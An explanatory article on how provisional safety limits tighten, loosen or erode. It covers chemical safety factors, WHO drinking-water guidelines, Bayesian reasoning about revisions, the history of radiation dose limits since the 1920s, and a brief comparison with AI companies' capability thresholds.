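# Whether provisional safety limits tighten or erode over time

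## What is a provisional safety limit, and how can it change?

A safety limit is the most exposure to a hazard that an authority will allow, such as milligrams of a preservative per day, parts of a solvent per million parts of workplace air, or a dose of radiation per year. Regulators and companies often need a limit years before anyone knows at what level harm begins, so they issue a provisional one, which they expect to revise because the evidence is incomplete. These limits may be labelled "provisional", "interim", "temporary" or "tentative", or have no label. In 1946, an association of American workplace-health specialists published a list of limits for 131 gases, vapours, dusts, fumes and mists "with the definite understanding that it be subject to annual revision", according to the International Labour Organization's *Occupational Exposure Limits* (2011).

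New evidence of harm may lower a provisional limit, new evidence of safety may raise it, and cost, lobbying or neglect may weaken it. Radiation protection, chemical regulation and food safety have decades of such revisions on record. In 2023, AI companies also began to publish thresholds, in their case for dangerous abilities in their models. Comparing the old number with the new one isn't enough to tell whether a limit has tightened or loosened, and it helps to know first where the number came from.

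### From an animal study to a number

Most limits for chemicals start with animals. Regulators would rather have studies of people, but nobody may poison volunteers to find out what harms them, and records of accidental exposure rarely include the dose. So researchers give groups of rats or mice different daily doses and look for the highest one at which they can detect no harm. Toxicologists call this the no-observed-adverse-effect level, or NOAEL. Regulators divide it by a safety factor (many agencies now prefer "uncertainty factor") to allow for what the study cannot tell them:

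limit = NOAEL ÷ safety factor

Suppose rats can take 100 milligrams of a food additive per kilogram of body weight every day without detectable harm, but fall ill at the next higher dose tested.

- People may be more sensitive than rats, so the regulator divides by 10, which leaves 10 mg/kg.
- Some people are more sensitive than others, so the regulator divides by 10 again, which leaves 1 mg/kg.

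The result is an acceptable daily intake (ADI), the amount a person can eat every day for life without appreciable risk. The UN's food and health agencies, FAO and WHO, give this definition in *Principles and Methods for the Risk Assessment of Chemicals in Food*. An adult of 60 kg could eat 60 mg a day. For contaminants, which nobody adds on purpose, the agencies call the limit a "tolerable" intake but calculate it the same way.

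WHO's *Guidelines for drinking-water quality* (2022) explains how to convert a daily intake into a limit for drinking water. The regulator multiplies the intake by body weight and by the share of the total that may come from water, then divides by the litres a person drinks each day. With WHO's usual assumptions of 60 kg, 20% and 2 litres, an intake of 1 mg/kg gives a limit of 1 × 60 × 0.2 ÷ 2 = 6 mg per litre. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assumes an adult weighs 70 kg, which would make the limit 7 mg per litre. Regulators can revise any of these inputs, so the limit can change without new experiments on the chemical.

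The factor of 100 was not measured either. Lehman and Fitzhugh, two scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed it in 1954. The US Environmental Protection Agency later called the original choice "rather arbitrary" in *Reference Dose (RfD)* (1993), but added that later analysis gave the factor some support. An international committee on food additives endorsed the factor in June 1957. According to *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment*, the committee meant it to cover many concerns, including the difficulty of estimating what people eat and the chance that chemicals reinforce one another. The interpretation of the factor as ten for differences between species and ten for variation among humans came later. EFSA's scientists reviewed the factor in October 2026. In *Guidance on default values and uncertainty factors*, Bennekou,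 Allende and colleagues (2026) kept it because it is used worldwide and changing it would need international agreement. They also asked EFSA to convene an international group to examine its basis.

EPA uses a larger factor when the data are limited. In its hypothetical example, rats show no harm at 5 mg/kg, but the study lasted only 90 days. EPA multiplies the usual factor of 100 by 10 for the short duration, then lowers the result from 1,000 to 800 because the study used unusually many animals. The limit is 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.006 mg/kg. If the lowest dose tested had been 25 mg/kg and had caused harm, EPA would multiply the factor by 10 again, and the limit would be 25 ÷ 8,000, or about 0.003 mg/kg.

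The size of an extra factor is partly a matter of convention. For the step from a reliable 90-day study to lifetime exposure, Bennekou and colleagues recommend a factor of 2 where EPA used 10. With a factor of 2, and without EPA's adjustment for the number of animals, the same rat data would give a limit of 5 ÷ 200 = 0.025 mg/kg, about four times EPA's figure. EPA says that toxicologists regard an ADI as a "soft" estimate whose uncertainty can span a factor of ten, so a revision by a factor of two or three may reveal little about the hazard. EPA also mentions a non-biological use for extra factors, which is that a stricter limit gives others an incentive to produce the missing data.

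### Hazards with no assumed safe dose

Dividing by a safety factor only works if there is a harmless dose to divide. For ionising radiation and chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, regulators usually assume that no dose is harmless. In radiation protection, this assumption is called the linear no-threshold model. Under this model, the added cancer risk is proportional to the dose, however low, so halving the dose halves the added risk. The model is very hard to check at low doses because a few extra cancers are difficult to detect among the many that have other causes.

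Under such a model, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, because experiments alone can't determine the limit. FAO/WHO describe that as a question for risk managers, who weigh social, economic and political factors and the benefits of the exposure alongside the science. For drinking water, WHO sets the acceptable risk at one extra case of cancer per 100,000 people who drink the water for 70 years. If a model puts the risk at 1 in 1,000 for water with 50 micrograms per litre of some chemical, the guideline value would be a hundredth of that concentration, 0.5 micrograms per litre. WHO treats the estimated risk as an upper bound, since the true risk may be close to zero, and tells countries that prefer a risk of 1 in a million to divide the guideline value by ten.

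An occupational exposure limit is the highest concentration of a substance in workplace air that a rule or expert body allows, usually as an average over a shift. ILO describes how some people justified a cancer risk of about 1 in 1,000 for such limits on the grounds that the overall risk of a fatal injury at work was already about that high. That is a hundred times the risk WHO accepts in water, for reasons unrelated to toxicology.

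The other option is to set the limit at what industry can achieve. Radiation protection combines this with a dose limit that nobody may exceed. Below that limit, the operator must still reduce doses to a level "as low as reasonably achievable", a rule known as ALARA. *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) traces ALARA to the linear no-threshold model. The connection makes sense, because if every dose carries some risk, reducing doses that are already below the limit still reduces risk.

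Feasibility also affects limits for substances that do have a safe dose. The American workplace limits aim to protect "nearly all workers", and the ILO explains that levels low enough to protect the most sensitive people were traditionally considered infeasible for engineering or economic reasons.

### Two opposite meanings of "provisional"

A limit can therefore be provisional because its issuer added extra caution, or because its issuer could not get anyone to do better. WHO marks the difference with letters, which WHO's *A global overview of national regulations and standards for drinking-water quality* (2018) explains:

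- P means that the health data are uncertain. WHO treats a value as provisional whenever the safety factors multiply to 1,000 or more.
- A means that laboratories cannot reliably measure anything lower.
- T means that water treatment cannot reach anything lower.
- D means that a stricter value might get in the way of disinfection, and WHO considers germs the more urgent danger.

A value marked P may be far below the concentration that would hurt anyone, while a value marked A or T is above the one that the health calculation produced. "Provisional" can therefore describe a limit that is probably too strict or one that is known to be too lax, and the word alone doesn't tell a reader which. WHO might be able to relax a P value after a toxicity study is finished. It would have reason to tighten an A or T value if a better filter or a more sensitive instrument became available.

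Many countries have adopted WHO's arsenic guideline, which is based on feasibility, as their own standard. The guideline of 0.01 mg per litre is provisional on both counts, A and T. In a survey with data up to 2015, WHO found that 102 of 104 countries and territories had a standard for arsenic. Of these, 79 had adopted 0.01 mg per litre, 22 allowed more, and one allowed less.

Some provisional limits also have an expiry date, such as the international food additives committee's temporary ADIs, which are set with a larger safety factor. Most have no such date, so someone has to decide to reopen them.

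### How a limit can change

The number is the easiest thing to track and only one of seven things that can move.

- Number. WHO raised its guideline for barium in water from 0.7 to 1.3 mg per litre in 2017, after revising its risk assessment.
- Scope, meaning the people, places or substances that the limit covers. A rule for factories might come to include building sites.
- Measurement. Chile took over the American workplace limits but multiplied them by 0.8, because Chileans worked a 48-hour week. Had it copied the figures unchanged, a worker could have breathed in a fifth more of each substance per week than an American on 40 hours.
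- Deadline. Five more years to comply means five more years at the old exposure.
- Enforcement. The Soviet Union set some workplace limits so low that they were meant to rule out even reversible effects. ILO sees little sign that workplaces ever met them.
- Consequence, or what follows when someone exceeds the limit. In 1968 a US law incorporated an advisory list of limits for about 400 chemicals. The figures stayed the same and became binding on the firms that the law covered.
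- Withdrawal. The issuer drops the limit, or a rule that worked alongside it.

A current US proposal belongs under the last heading. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation*, reported in July that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants to replace ALARA with a "graded approach", with stricter measures as doses near the limit. The dose limits would stay the same, so a table of them would not show the change. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, says that it is not lowering the bar on safety. Pappas points out that people who live near nuclear facilities could receive higher doses than they do now.

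Three terms describe the direction of a change.

A limit tightens when it becomes more protective, whether through a lower permitted dose, a wider scope, an earlier deadline or a stronger consequence. In the South African gold mines, the limit for quartz dust was 8.5 million particles per cubic foot of air in 1916 and later fell to 5 million.

Loosening is justified when it rests on better evidence that the earlier limit was stricter than its purpose required. WHO used to allot 10% of a chemical's tolerable intake to drinking water when it lacked data on other sources. It found this "excessively conservative" and raised the share to 20%. In the worked example above, this change would raise the limit from 3 to 6 mg per litre, and total intake from food and water should still stay within the ADI.

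Erosion is a loss of protection that new evidence of safety does not justify. It can result from a change to the limit's text or from weaker enforcement, but it can also happen even when neither changes. For example, at the same limit of 6 mg per litre, two litres of water supply 12 of the 60 mg that an adult can safely take in each day, which leaves 48 mg for everything else. If manufacturers start using the chemical widely and people come to eat 80 mg a day in their food, the total reaches 92 mg, and the unchanged water limit no longer keeps intake within the safe amount.

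Erosion and justified loosening look identical in a list of old and new limits. Telling them apart requires reading the issuer's reasons and checking whether the evidence existed at the time. The definition of erosion deliberately makes no exception for cost. If a regulator raises a limit because compliance costs too much, the change counts as erosion unless someone has learned that the substance is safer than previously thought, even if the decision is sensible.

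### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

A safety framework is a document in which an AI company says how it will identify and manage catastrophic risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023, and by March 2025 twelve companies had one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that helped invent the idea. Nine of the twelve frameworks included capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to help someone build a biological weapon, that triggers specified safeguards or decisions when a model reaches it.

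In outline, the company tests a model, typically before release and sometimes during training, and compares the results with the threshold. If the model is close to it, the company tightens security to prevent theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and restricts what users can get the model to do. If these safeguards are not ready, the company is supposed to stop. METR found conditions for halting deployment in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting development in seven. All twelve provided for updates, so these thresholds are in effect provisional limits.

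Unlike a chemical limit, these thresholds have no NOAEL to start from and no customary factor of 100, and METR notes that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk would be. Most are also described in words, so a company can move one by rewriting a sentence. Passing a threshold triggers a requirement for safeguards, so a model may pass one without anyone breaking a rule if those safeguards are in place.

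A threshold is stricter if it triggers safeguards at a lower level of ability. For example, a company might promise extra security once its model can do a day of a skilled engineer's work unaided. If it later changes "a day" to "a week", it has loosened the threshold, even though a "higher threshold" sounds stricter.

The other kinds of change apply here too. A company can narrow the scope by dropping a whole category of risk. It can switch to tests that miss some of what a model can do, so that the model is recorded as crossing the threshold later than it actually does. Or it can leave the threshold unchanged but replace a promise to halt with a promise to hold a review.

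## Which way should limits move if they only follow the evidence?

A committee that based its limits only on evidence, ignoring cost and lobbying and giving every study the weight it deserved, would still change those limits as new studies came in. Most of the changes would loosen them. If real limits have mostly tightened, something other than careful reading of the evidence probably contributed.

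### Best estimates have no predictable direction

If the committee expected next year's study to lower its best estimate of the dose at which harm begins, it would already have a reason to lower that estimate today. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999), in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise*, state this as a rule for risk analysis: a researcher can expect to learn something from an experiment but "cannot know what to expect to learn". For example, an assessor who puts a 5% chance on a cancer risk being above some level should also put a 5% chance on perfect information showing that it is.

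Statisticians call a committee like this one Bayesian because it updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. Its present estimate equals the average of its possible next estimates, weighted by how likely each is. Rises and falls need not be equally common, because many small rises can balance a rare large fall. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, describe a politician who will lose an election if he makes a single gaffe. Each quiet day raises his chances slightly and a gaffe cuts them to zero, so a rational observer might revise upwards for weeks. The same could happen with a chemical in wide use, where each year without reported illness slightly raises confidence in its safety and one bad study would lower it sharply.

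Augenblick and Rabin also work out how much a rational person's beliefs should move. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. If the person updates by Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

Suppose someone watches two coin tosses and wants to know whether both will land heads. The probability starts at 1/4, so the uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0 and the movement is 1/16. If it is heads, the probability rises to 1/2 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. The average movement is 3/16, which matches the initial uncertainty, as it should. When Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to over three thousand people forecasting geopolitical events, the forecasters' beliefs moved about 20%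 more than their gain in certainty warranted. Prices in a large sports betting market moved about as much as they should have.

The test doesn't work on a bare list of exposure limits. Doses have no natural scale like the 0 to 1 range of probabilities, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that any single series of point estimates, however erratic, could come from a rational person receiving some pattern of evidence. To judge the series, we also need to know how uncertain the person was at the time.

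### Why a cautious limit should usually rise

A safety limit is normally well below the best estimate of the harmful level. Some toxicologists now make this gap explicit. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dose–Response Assessment of Human Health Effects* (Chiu and Slob, 2015), the regulator chooses how large an effect to prevent, what share of people may still experience it, and how confident to be. *Advancing quantitative hazard banding using expanded probabilistic reference doses* uses the lower 95% confidence bound on the dose that affects 1% of the population, so there is about a 5% chance that the true dose is lower.

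Suppose a committee's best estimate is that a chemical starts to harm people at 100 mg a day, with even odds that the true figure is higher or lower. Errors in such estimates tend to multiply, so the committee treats the natural logarithm of the dose as normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1. It is then 90% sure that harm begins somewhere between 19 and 518 mg, a 27-fold range. Chiu and Slob's examples have 90% ranges of 40- to 60-fold, or standard deviations of about 1.1 to 1.2, so a real committee might be slightly less certain than this hypothetical one.

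The committee sets its limit at the 5th percentile:

limit = 100 × e^(−1.645 × 1) ≈ 19 mg a day

Then a new study halves the standard deviation to 0.5. Two things happen.

- The best estimate moves, and nobody can say in advance which way. The variance (the square of the standard deviation) was 1 and is now 0.25. The missing 0.75 is the variance of the new best estimate as seen before the study, so its standard deviation is √0.75, or about 0.87.
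- The gap between the best estimate and the limit shrinks. The limit used to be 19% of the best estimate. Now it is e^(−1.645 × 0.5), or 44%.

If the best estimate stays at 100, the limit rises to 44. This is also the median new limit, since the best estimate is as likely to go up as down. The limit falls below the old 19 only if the best estimate drops below 44, because 44% of 44 is about 19. The chance of that is about 17%, so about 83% of revisions loosen the limit.

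In a third of all cases, the limit rises even though the study shows that the chemical is more dangerous than the committee thought. This happens because the committee had been guarding against much worse possibilities, and the study has made most of them unlikely. The chance that harm begins below the limit is 5% both before and after the revision, so this is justified loosening. If another study halves the standard deviation again, the median limit rises to 66, and the chance of a rise is again 83%.

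A more cautious first limit has more room to rise. *Application of qualitative and quantitative uncertainty assessment tools* compares the current daily intake limit for the dioxin TCDD, which is at or below the 0.5th percentile in every case, with eight estimated distributions of what the limit should be. In the worked example, a committee that used the 0.5th percentile would start at 7.6 mg, and halving the standard deviation would raise its limit 93% of the time.

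Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, explain how limits can end up so low without anyone intending it. If a risk estimate multiplies five factors, and the assessor uses twice the expected value for each, the estimate will be 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk. They think the bias is likely to be greatest early on, when the data are weakest. When EPA decided to prioritize benzene emissions from one type of chemical plant, its estimates of those emissions were about five times its final estimates.

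But not every limit is this cautious. Chiu and Slob note that the traditional safety-factor method doesn't quantify the risk that remains at the limit, and that this risk may differ between chemicals. Finkel, in *Has Risk Assessment Become Too Conservative*, warned against hasty changes when EPA began to lower some of its risk estimates. The benchmark predicts loosening only where a limit has a margin for uncertainty and research reduces that uncertainty.

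### When only bad news prompts a review

Committees don't have time to revise a limit after every study, as they ideally would, and alarming results are more likely than others to prompt a review. This changes the published record even if every review is impartial.

With the same numbers, if the committee reopens a limit only when the new best estimate is lower than the old one, which happens half the time, about 34% of the recorded revisions tighten the limit, up from 17%. If it waits until the best estimate has fallen by at least half, 81% of its revisions tighten the limit. If it acts only when a study shows that the existing limit is too high, all of them do. For every 100 chemicals studied, the record would then contain 17 reductions and no increases. The other 83 limits would stay in force even though they are stricter than the committee's own rule requires.

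Selection can also favor looser limits. If manufacturers paid for the studies and submitted only those that supported a higher limit, every recorded revision would loosen the limit.

Augenblick and Rabin consider a similar problem, in which people choose when to report their beliefs. Their result still holds over the whole series of reports, provided that someone eventually learns the truth and adds it at the end. For most chemicals, nobody ever learns the exact dose at which harm begins. The nearest substitute is to check the limits that nobody reopened against current evidence.

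### When the committee knows less than it thinks

Suppose the committee reports a standard deviation of 0.5 when it should have said 1. It sets the limit at 44 instead of 19 and believes there is a 5% chance that harm begins below it. The real chance is about 21%, so if the committee later learned the exact harmful dose, it would have to tighten the limit about four times as often as it expected.

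Limits can tighten even more if the committee has underestimated its uncertainty. Suppose it thought the standard deviation was 0.5 when it was really 1. If a study then reduces the real figure to 0.5, the gap between the best estimate and the limit stays the same, so the limit moves with the best estimate and falls half the time. If the study only reduces it to 0.7, about 68% of revisions tighten the limit. The committee might even have to tighten without a new study, because once it admits that the standard deviation was 1, its own rule requires it to cut the limit from 44 to 19.

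Some of the best evidence on how common this kind of mistake is comes from physics, where researchers have long published error bars. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants* (1986), Henrion and Fischhoff compared successive measurements of quantities such as the speed of light. According to Hammitt and Shlyakhter, new results were more than 2.3 reported standard deviations from the old ones between about 10% and 40% of the time. With accurate error bars, the rate would be about 2%. Reporting half the true standard deviation, as the imaginary committee did, would produce a rate of 25%.

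Forecasts can be much worse. Hammitt and Shlyakhter looked at 382 forecasts of 1990 US energy demand made in 1983, 1985 and 1987. They assumed the published high and low values were one standard deviation from the central forecast. On that assumption, 67 forecasts were wrong by more than ten standard deviations. The 1987 forecasts were generally closer to the truth than those from 1983, but their ranges were also narrower, so the forecasters remained overconfident.

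Experts aren't always overconfident. Weather forecasters give quite accurate probabilities, which Hammitt and Shlyakhter attribute to making many similar forecasts and quickly finding out whether they were right. A committee that sets a limit for lifetime exposure may wait decades to find out, so it seems more likely to resemble the physicists. Shlyakhter (1994), in *An Improved Framework for Uncertainty Analysis*, suggests using the sizes of past errors to allow for errors that experts don't suspect. In the example, this could mean doubling the stated standard deviation and starting at 19.

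Overconfidence can also turn one mistake into a long trend. Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes Henrion and Fischhoff's graph of speed-of-light measurements, which cluster around one value for years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. In another of Jeng's cases, Einstein and de Haas expected the electron's g-factor, a magnetic property, to be 1, and measured 1.02 in 1915. The correct value is roughly 2. The American physicist Barnett had independently found 2.0 and 2.3, but after hearing of their result he repeated his experiments and reported values between 1.1 and 1.4.

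If committees are similarly reluctant to depart from their predecessors' figures, they may correct a large error in several small steps, all in the same direction. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports evidence from experiments and market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. A committee that moves a limit only part of the way after a decisive study will probably have to move it again, so five successive cuts might reflect one discovery.

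### When costs or attitudes change

Some limits depend on what industry can achieve. Suppose the best affordable filter leaves people taking in 60 mg a day. The committee sets the limit there, even though it sees a 30% chance that harm begins at a lower dose. A cheaper filter later makes 30 mg possible. If the committee lowers the limit to 30 mg, the chance that harm begins below the limit drops to 11%, although nobody has learned anything new about the chemical.

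As long as costs keep falling, such a limit should go down until it reaches 19, the level the committee would have chosen on health grounds. After that, cheaper filters give no further reason to tighten it, and new research would usually push it up. A limit for a carcinogen with no assumed safe dose has no natural stopping point unless the authority names a risk it considers acceptable.

Changes in a limit like this may reflect an industry's finances more than the hazard. Nichols and Zeckhauser argue that when regulators lack explicit risk estimates, they tend to base policy on what is available and affordable. Thriving industries then spend heavily on trivial risks while weaker ones leave much larger risks in place. A slump could also lead a regulator to raise a limit.

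Society may also become less willing to accept risk. If the committee tolerates only a 1% chance of harm beginning below the limit, instead of 5%, the limit falls from 19 to 9.8 mg with no new evidence. But research can easily outweigh this. If the study that halved the standard deviation arrives at the same time, the median limit is 31 mg and about 71% of revisions still loosen the limit. To keep the median at 19 mg, the committee would have to cut the accepted chance from 5% to about 0.05%.

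Tolerance for a given risk may rise over time as well as fall. *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks* reports that people overrespond to novel threats. If this reaction fades as a hazard becomes familiar, people might later accept a higher limit even if nobody has learned more about the hazard.

### Reading a trend

If most limits loosened over time, the committee could have followed the evidence perfectly or given in to lobbying. To tell which, one has to check whether new evidence supported each increase and whether the new limit still leaves a margin for what remains unknown.

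Tightening is harder to reconcile with the benchmark. If each revision has a 17% chance of tightening, the chance that at least ten out of twenty independent revisions do so is less than 1 in 1,000. But real revisions are often not independent, since one change of method could lower dozens of limits at once. And a count can show only that some assumption is wrong, without identifying it. For that, other evidence is needed:

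- If bad news decides what gets reviewed, the limits that nobody reopened should include many that are now stricter than necessary.
- If committees were overconfident, later estimates should fall outside the earlier stated ranges too often, in both directions.
- If feasibility set the limits, cuts should follow cheaper controls or better instruments, including where the health evidence stayed the same.
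- If society became less tolerant, regulators should have lowered the risk they call acceptable, or chosen a larger margin for the same data.

Several of these can be true of the same limit. A single chemical's history is weak evidence for any of them, because even the ideal committee tightens the limit about one time in six.

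## How have radiation dose limits changed since the 1920s?

The recommended maximum radiation dose for workers fell from about 700 millisieverts (mSv) a year in 1925 to an average of 20 mSv a year in 1990, and no revision in between raised it. This is the opposite of the trend the benchmark predicts. The millisievert is a unit of dose that accounts for how much harm each type of radiation does. According to Pappas, the average American receives about 6.2 mSv a year from natural and human-made sources.

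American documents use the rem, which equals 10 mSv. Older ones use the roentgen, which is about 1 rem for X-rays and gamma rays. Most of the recommendations came from the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent body of specialists, and its American counterpart, the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements (NCRP). Their limits bind employers only where a government adopts them.

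The conversions below assume 300 working days or 50 working weeks a year.

| Date | Limit as issued | mSv a year | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Workers, whole body** | | | |
| 1925 | Mutscheller: 1/100 of a skin-reddening dose per month | about 700 | No visible injury at ten times this dose |
| 1934 | International committee: 0.2 roentgen a day | about 600 | No visible injury |
| 1934 or 1936 | US committee: 0.1 roentgen a day | about 300 | No visible injury |
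| 1949 | Chalk River conference: 0.3 rem a week to bone marrow | about 150 | Animal experiments, better measurement of dose inside the body |
| 1957–58 | ICRP and NCRP: 5 rem a year | 50 | Fear of inherited damage |
| 1977 | ICRP: 5 rem a year | 50 | Risk similar to that in safe industries |
| 1990 | ICRP: 10 rem over five years, at most 5 in any one | 20 on average | Higher estimates of cancer risk |
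| **Public** | | | |
| 1958 | NCRP: 0.5 rem a year | 5 | Fear of inherited damage |
| 1985–90 | ICRP: 0.1 rem a year | 1 | Cancer risk, comparison with natural background |
| **Workers, lens of the eye** | | | |
| Before 2011 | 15 rem a year | 150 | Prevention of cataracts |
| 2011 | ICRP: 2 rem a year, averaged over five years | 20 on average | Cataracts at lower doses than expected |

### When no visible injury meant a safe dose

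The first recommended limit, in 1902, was roughly 30,000 mSv a year. It was based on the smallest daily amount that visibly fogged a photographic plate and had little to do with biology.

Arthur Mutscheller proposed a "tolerance dose" to American X-ray specialists in September 1924 and published it the next year. He studied doctors and technicians who worked in shielded rooms, estimating their exposure from the settings of the X-ray tube, their distance from it and the time they spent there. They received about a tenth of a skin-reddening dose each month, and none showed signs of injury. He set the limit at a tenth of that amount as a safety margin. Rolf Sievert, in Sweden, arrived at about the same limit in a similar way.

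This method could only detect injuries that had already appeared. Animal experiments had shown by 1903 that X-rays could cause cancer, but solid tumours typically appear 25 to 40 years after exposure, and Röntgen had discovered X-rays only in 1895. A technician's apparent good health in 1924 was therefore weak evidence that his dose would not cause cancer.

In the 1930s, an international committee recommended a limit of 0.2 roentgen a day, and an American committee recommended 0.1. Histories differ on whether the American limit dates from 1934 or 1936. It was about half of Mutscheller's limit, but the difference may reflect rounding, or differences in how Americans and Europeans measured the roentgen, rather than new evidence about the hazard. Both committees still based their limits on the absence of observed harm. The American limit for radium inside the body, set in 1941, had a firmer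 basis because it drew on a decade of observations of 27 exposed people. It had hardly changed by the mid-1990s.

### The cut of 1949

In 1949, specialists from the United States, Canada and Britain met at Chalk River, Ontario, and agreed on a limit of 0.3 rem a week for bone marrow. That was half what the American daily limit allowed over a six-day week. ICRP adopted the new figure in 1953 and NCRP followed in 1954.

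The conference's case for the cut drew on many animal experiments from during and after the war, and on new ways to calculate how much radiation reaches different depths in the body. The conference doesn't seem to have been responding to evidence of injury among workers who had kept within the old limit of 0.1 roentgen a day.

The conference also recommended a limit of 0.6 rem a week for skin. The old limit of 0.1 roentgen a day added up to 0.6 over a six-day week, so it effectively remained in place for skin, while the stricter limit applied to marrow. Weak X-rays lose much of their energy before they reach the marrow, so someone who worked only with those might not have noticed the change. It mattered more for workers exposed to penetrating gamma rays, and the atomic industry was employing more of these workers.

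### Fear of inherited damage

In 1957, the ICRP cut the permitted dose by another two thirds, to 5 rem a year. The NCRP's 1958 version limited the lifetime total to 5 rem for every year of age past 18, which allowed 235 rem by age 65.

The main worry was damage to future generations. High doses caused mutations in fruit flies and mammals, and an early analysis of births to survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki seemed to show an unusual ratio of boys to girls. Geneticists would expect such a shift if radiation had damaged the mothers' X chromosomes, because a harmful mutation there kills sons more often than daughters.

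Fallout from bomb tests exposed whole populations to radiation. If genetic damage is proportional to dose, a small dose to millions of people can produce as many harmful mutations as a large dose to a few thousand. The first annual limits for the public date from this period. In 1960, the Federal Radiation Council, which advised the US government, recommended yearly limits of 5 mSv for any individual and an average of 1.7 mSv across a population group.

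Later analysis showed that the first interpretation of the birth data was wrong. By 1961, specialists generally accepted that they had overestimated the genetic risk, and by the mid-1990s nobody had observed radiation-induced genetic changes in humans. That evidence alone would have justified raising the limit. But leukaemia had become more common among the survivors, and later so did solid tumours. The limit therefore stayed at 5 rem, and cancer replaced genetic harm as its main justification.

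### From tolerance to acceptable risk

A "tolerance dose" implies that the body can take that much radiation without harm. The survivor data showed no sign of such a level for cancer, so a limit alone was no longer enough. In 1959, ICRP recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable", and it later changed this to "as low as is reasonably achievable", according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) 2026 proposal to revise the US rules.

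In 1977, ICRP put the limit itself on a footing of acceptable risk. It reasoned roughly as follows:

- In industries that people regard as safe, about 1 worker in 10,000 dies in an accident each year.
- The survivor data suggested that each rem adds about a 1 in 10,000 chance of fatal cancer.
- Under a limit of 5 rem a year, the average worker would probably receive less than 1 rem, and so would face about the same risk as in a safe industry.

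A worker who actually received 5 rem every year would face five times that risk.

In October 1974, David Sowby, ICRP's scientific secretary, wrote to a colleague that the new method, which derived the limit from acceptable risk, gave exactly the limit they had used for two decades. This match is less reassuring than it sounds because the result depends on which industries count as safe and on how far below the limit the average worker stays. Other reasonable choices would have given a different number.

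Protection of the public became stricter in practice, although the main limit did not change. In November 1969, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory told a US Senate subcommittee that the public guidelines were dangerously lax. An NCRP committee drafted a defence of the existing figures, but in June 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, proposed tighter standards for power plants. Today, the US objective is for a nuclear plant's wastewater to expose the public to at most 0.03 mSv a year, about a thirtieth of the overall public limit.

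### The recalculated doses of the survivors

Most estimates of radiation risk rely on comparing cancers among atomic bomb survivors with the doses they received. Nobody measured those doses at the time, so physicists have to reconstruct them from the properties of the bombs, each survivor's distance from the explosion, and whatever shielded them.

In the early 1980s, researchers at Livermore recalculated how much of the radiation from the atomic bombs in Japan had been neutrons and how much gamma rays. The revised doses were lower but the number of cancers was the same, so each unit of dose had to be more dangerous than people had thought. The survivors were also getting older, and more of them were developing solid tumours.

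A made-up example shows how the two changes combine. Suppose a group received a total of 1,000,000 rem and had 100 extra deaths, a risk of 1 in 10,000 per rem. If the true total was 500,000 rem, the estimated risk doubles to 2 in 10,000. If the extra deaths later rise to 200, it doubles again to 4 in 10,000. Specialists' actual estimate reached that figure by about 1990, though the two changes may not have contributed equally.

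ICRP took most of a decade to act on this for workers. American and Japanese committees issued a joint statement on the new dose estimates in March 1986, and Preston and Pierce calculated their effect on cancer risk in 1987. ICRP met in Como that September but did not change the limits. Friends of the Earth objected, and in November Britain issued its own interim guidance on the implications of the revised risks. ICRP lowered the worker limit in 1990.

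ICRP had already moved towards a lower limit for the public in a 1985 statement. Dan Beninson, its chairman, argued in 1987 that the limit should reflect risk and match the dose people usually get from natural background radiation, which he put at about 1 mSv a year.

The survivor data provide the best example in this history of a limit being cut after evidence of harm. But the estimated risk had risen fourfold, so keeping the risk at the limit constant would have required a cut from 5 rem a year to 1.25. ICRP chose an average of 2 rem a year and still allowed 5 in a single year. By the measure ICRP had used in 1977, the new limit permitted more risk than the old one was meant to.

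When ICRP circulated a draft with a lower dose limit in 1990, it received dozens of responses totaling almost 600 pages. French authorities predicted "disastrous effects both on the public and the workers involved", arguing that a lower limit would frighten people and discredit the old one. In practice, the burden fell on employers whose staff regularly received more than 20 mSv a year. They had to add shielding, shorten jobs or divide the work among more people. Dividing the work lowers each person's dose but not necessarily the total. The five-year average gave employers some relief, since a worker could still receive 50 mSv in a year with unusually heavy maintenance.

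Public worry about radiation from routine reactor operation also pushed ICRP towards stricter limits, more than accidents such as Chernobyl did.

### Why the United States kept 50 mSv

When the NRC rewrote its rules in 1991, it adopted the lower public limit but kept the limit for workers at 5 rem a year. The NRC now attributes that choice to its "regulatory experience". A large part of that experience was with ALARA, which had already brought average doses well below both the American limit and the new international one, so a lower limit seemed to offer little benefit.

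In 2008, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended closer alignment with the International Commission on Radiological Protection, which had reviewed its system a year earlier and kept its dose limits. In 2012, the NRC's commissioners agreed to update the methods for calculating dose but rejected the staff's recommendation to prepare a lower limit for workers. The NRC requested comments in 2014 and received 90 individual replies and about 3,000 form letters. Most commenters opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety benefits would justify the cost. The NRC dropped the project in December 2016, concluding that the existing rules provided adequate protection.

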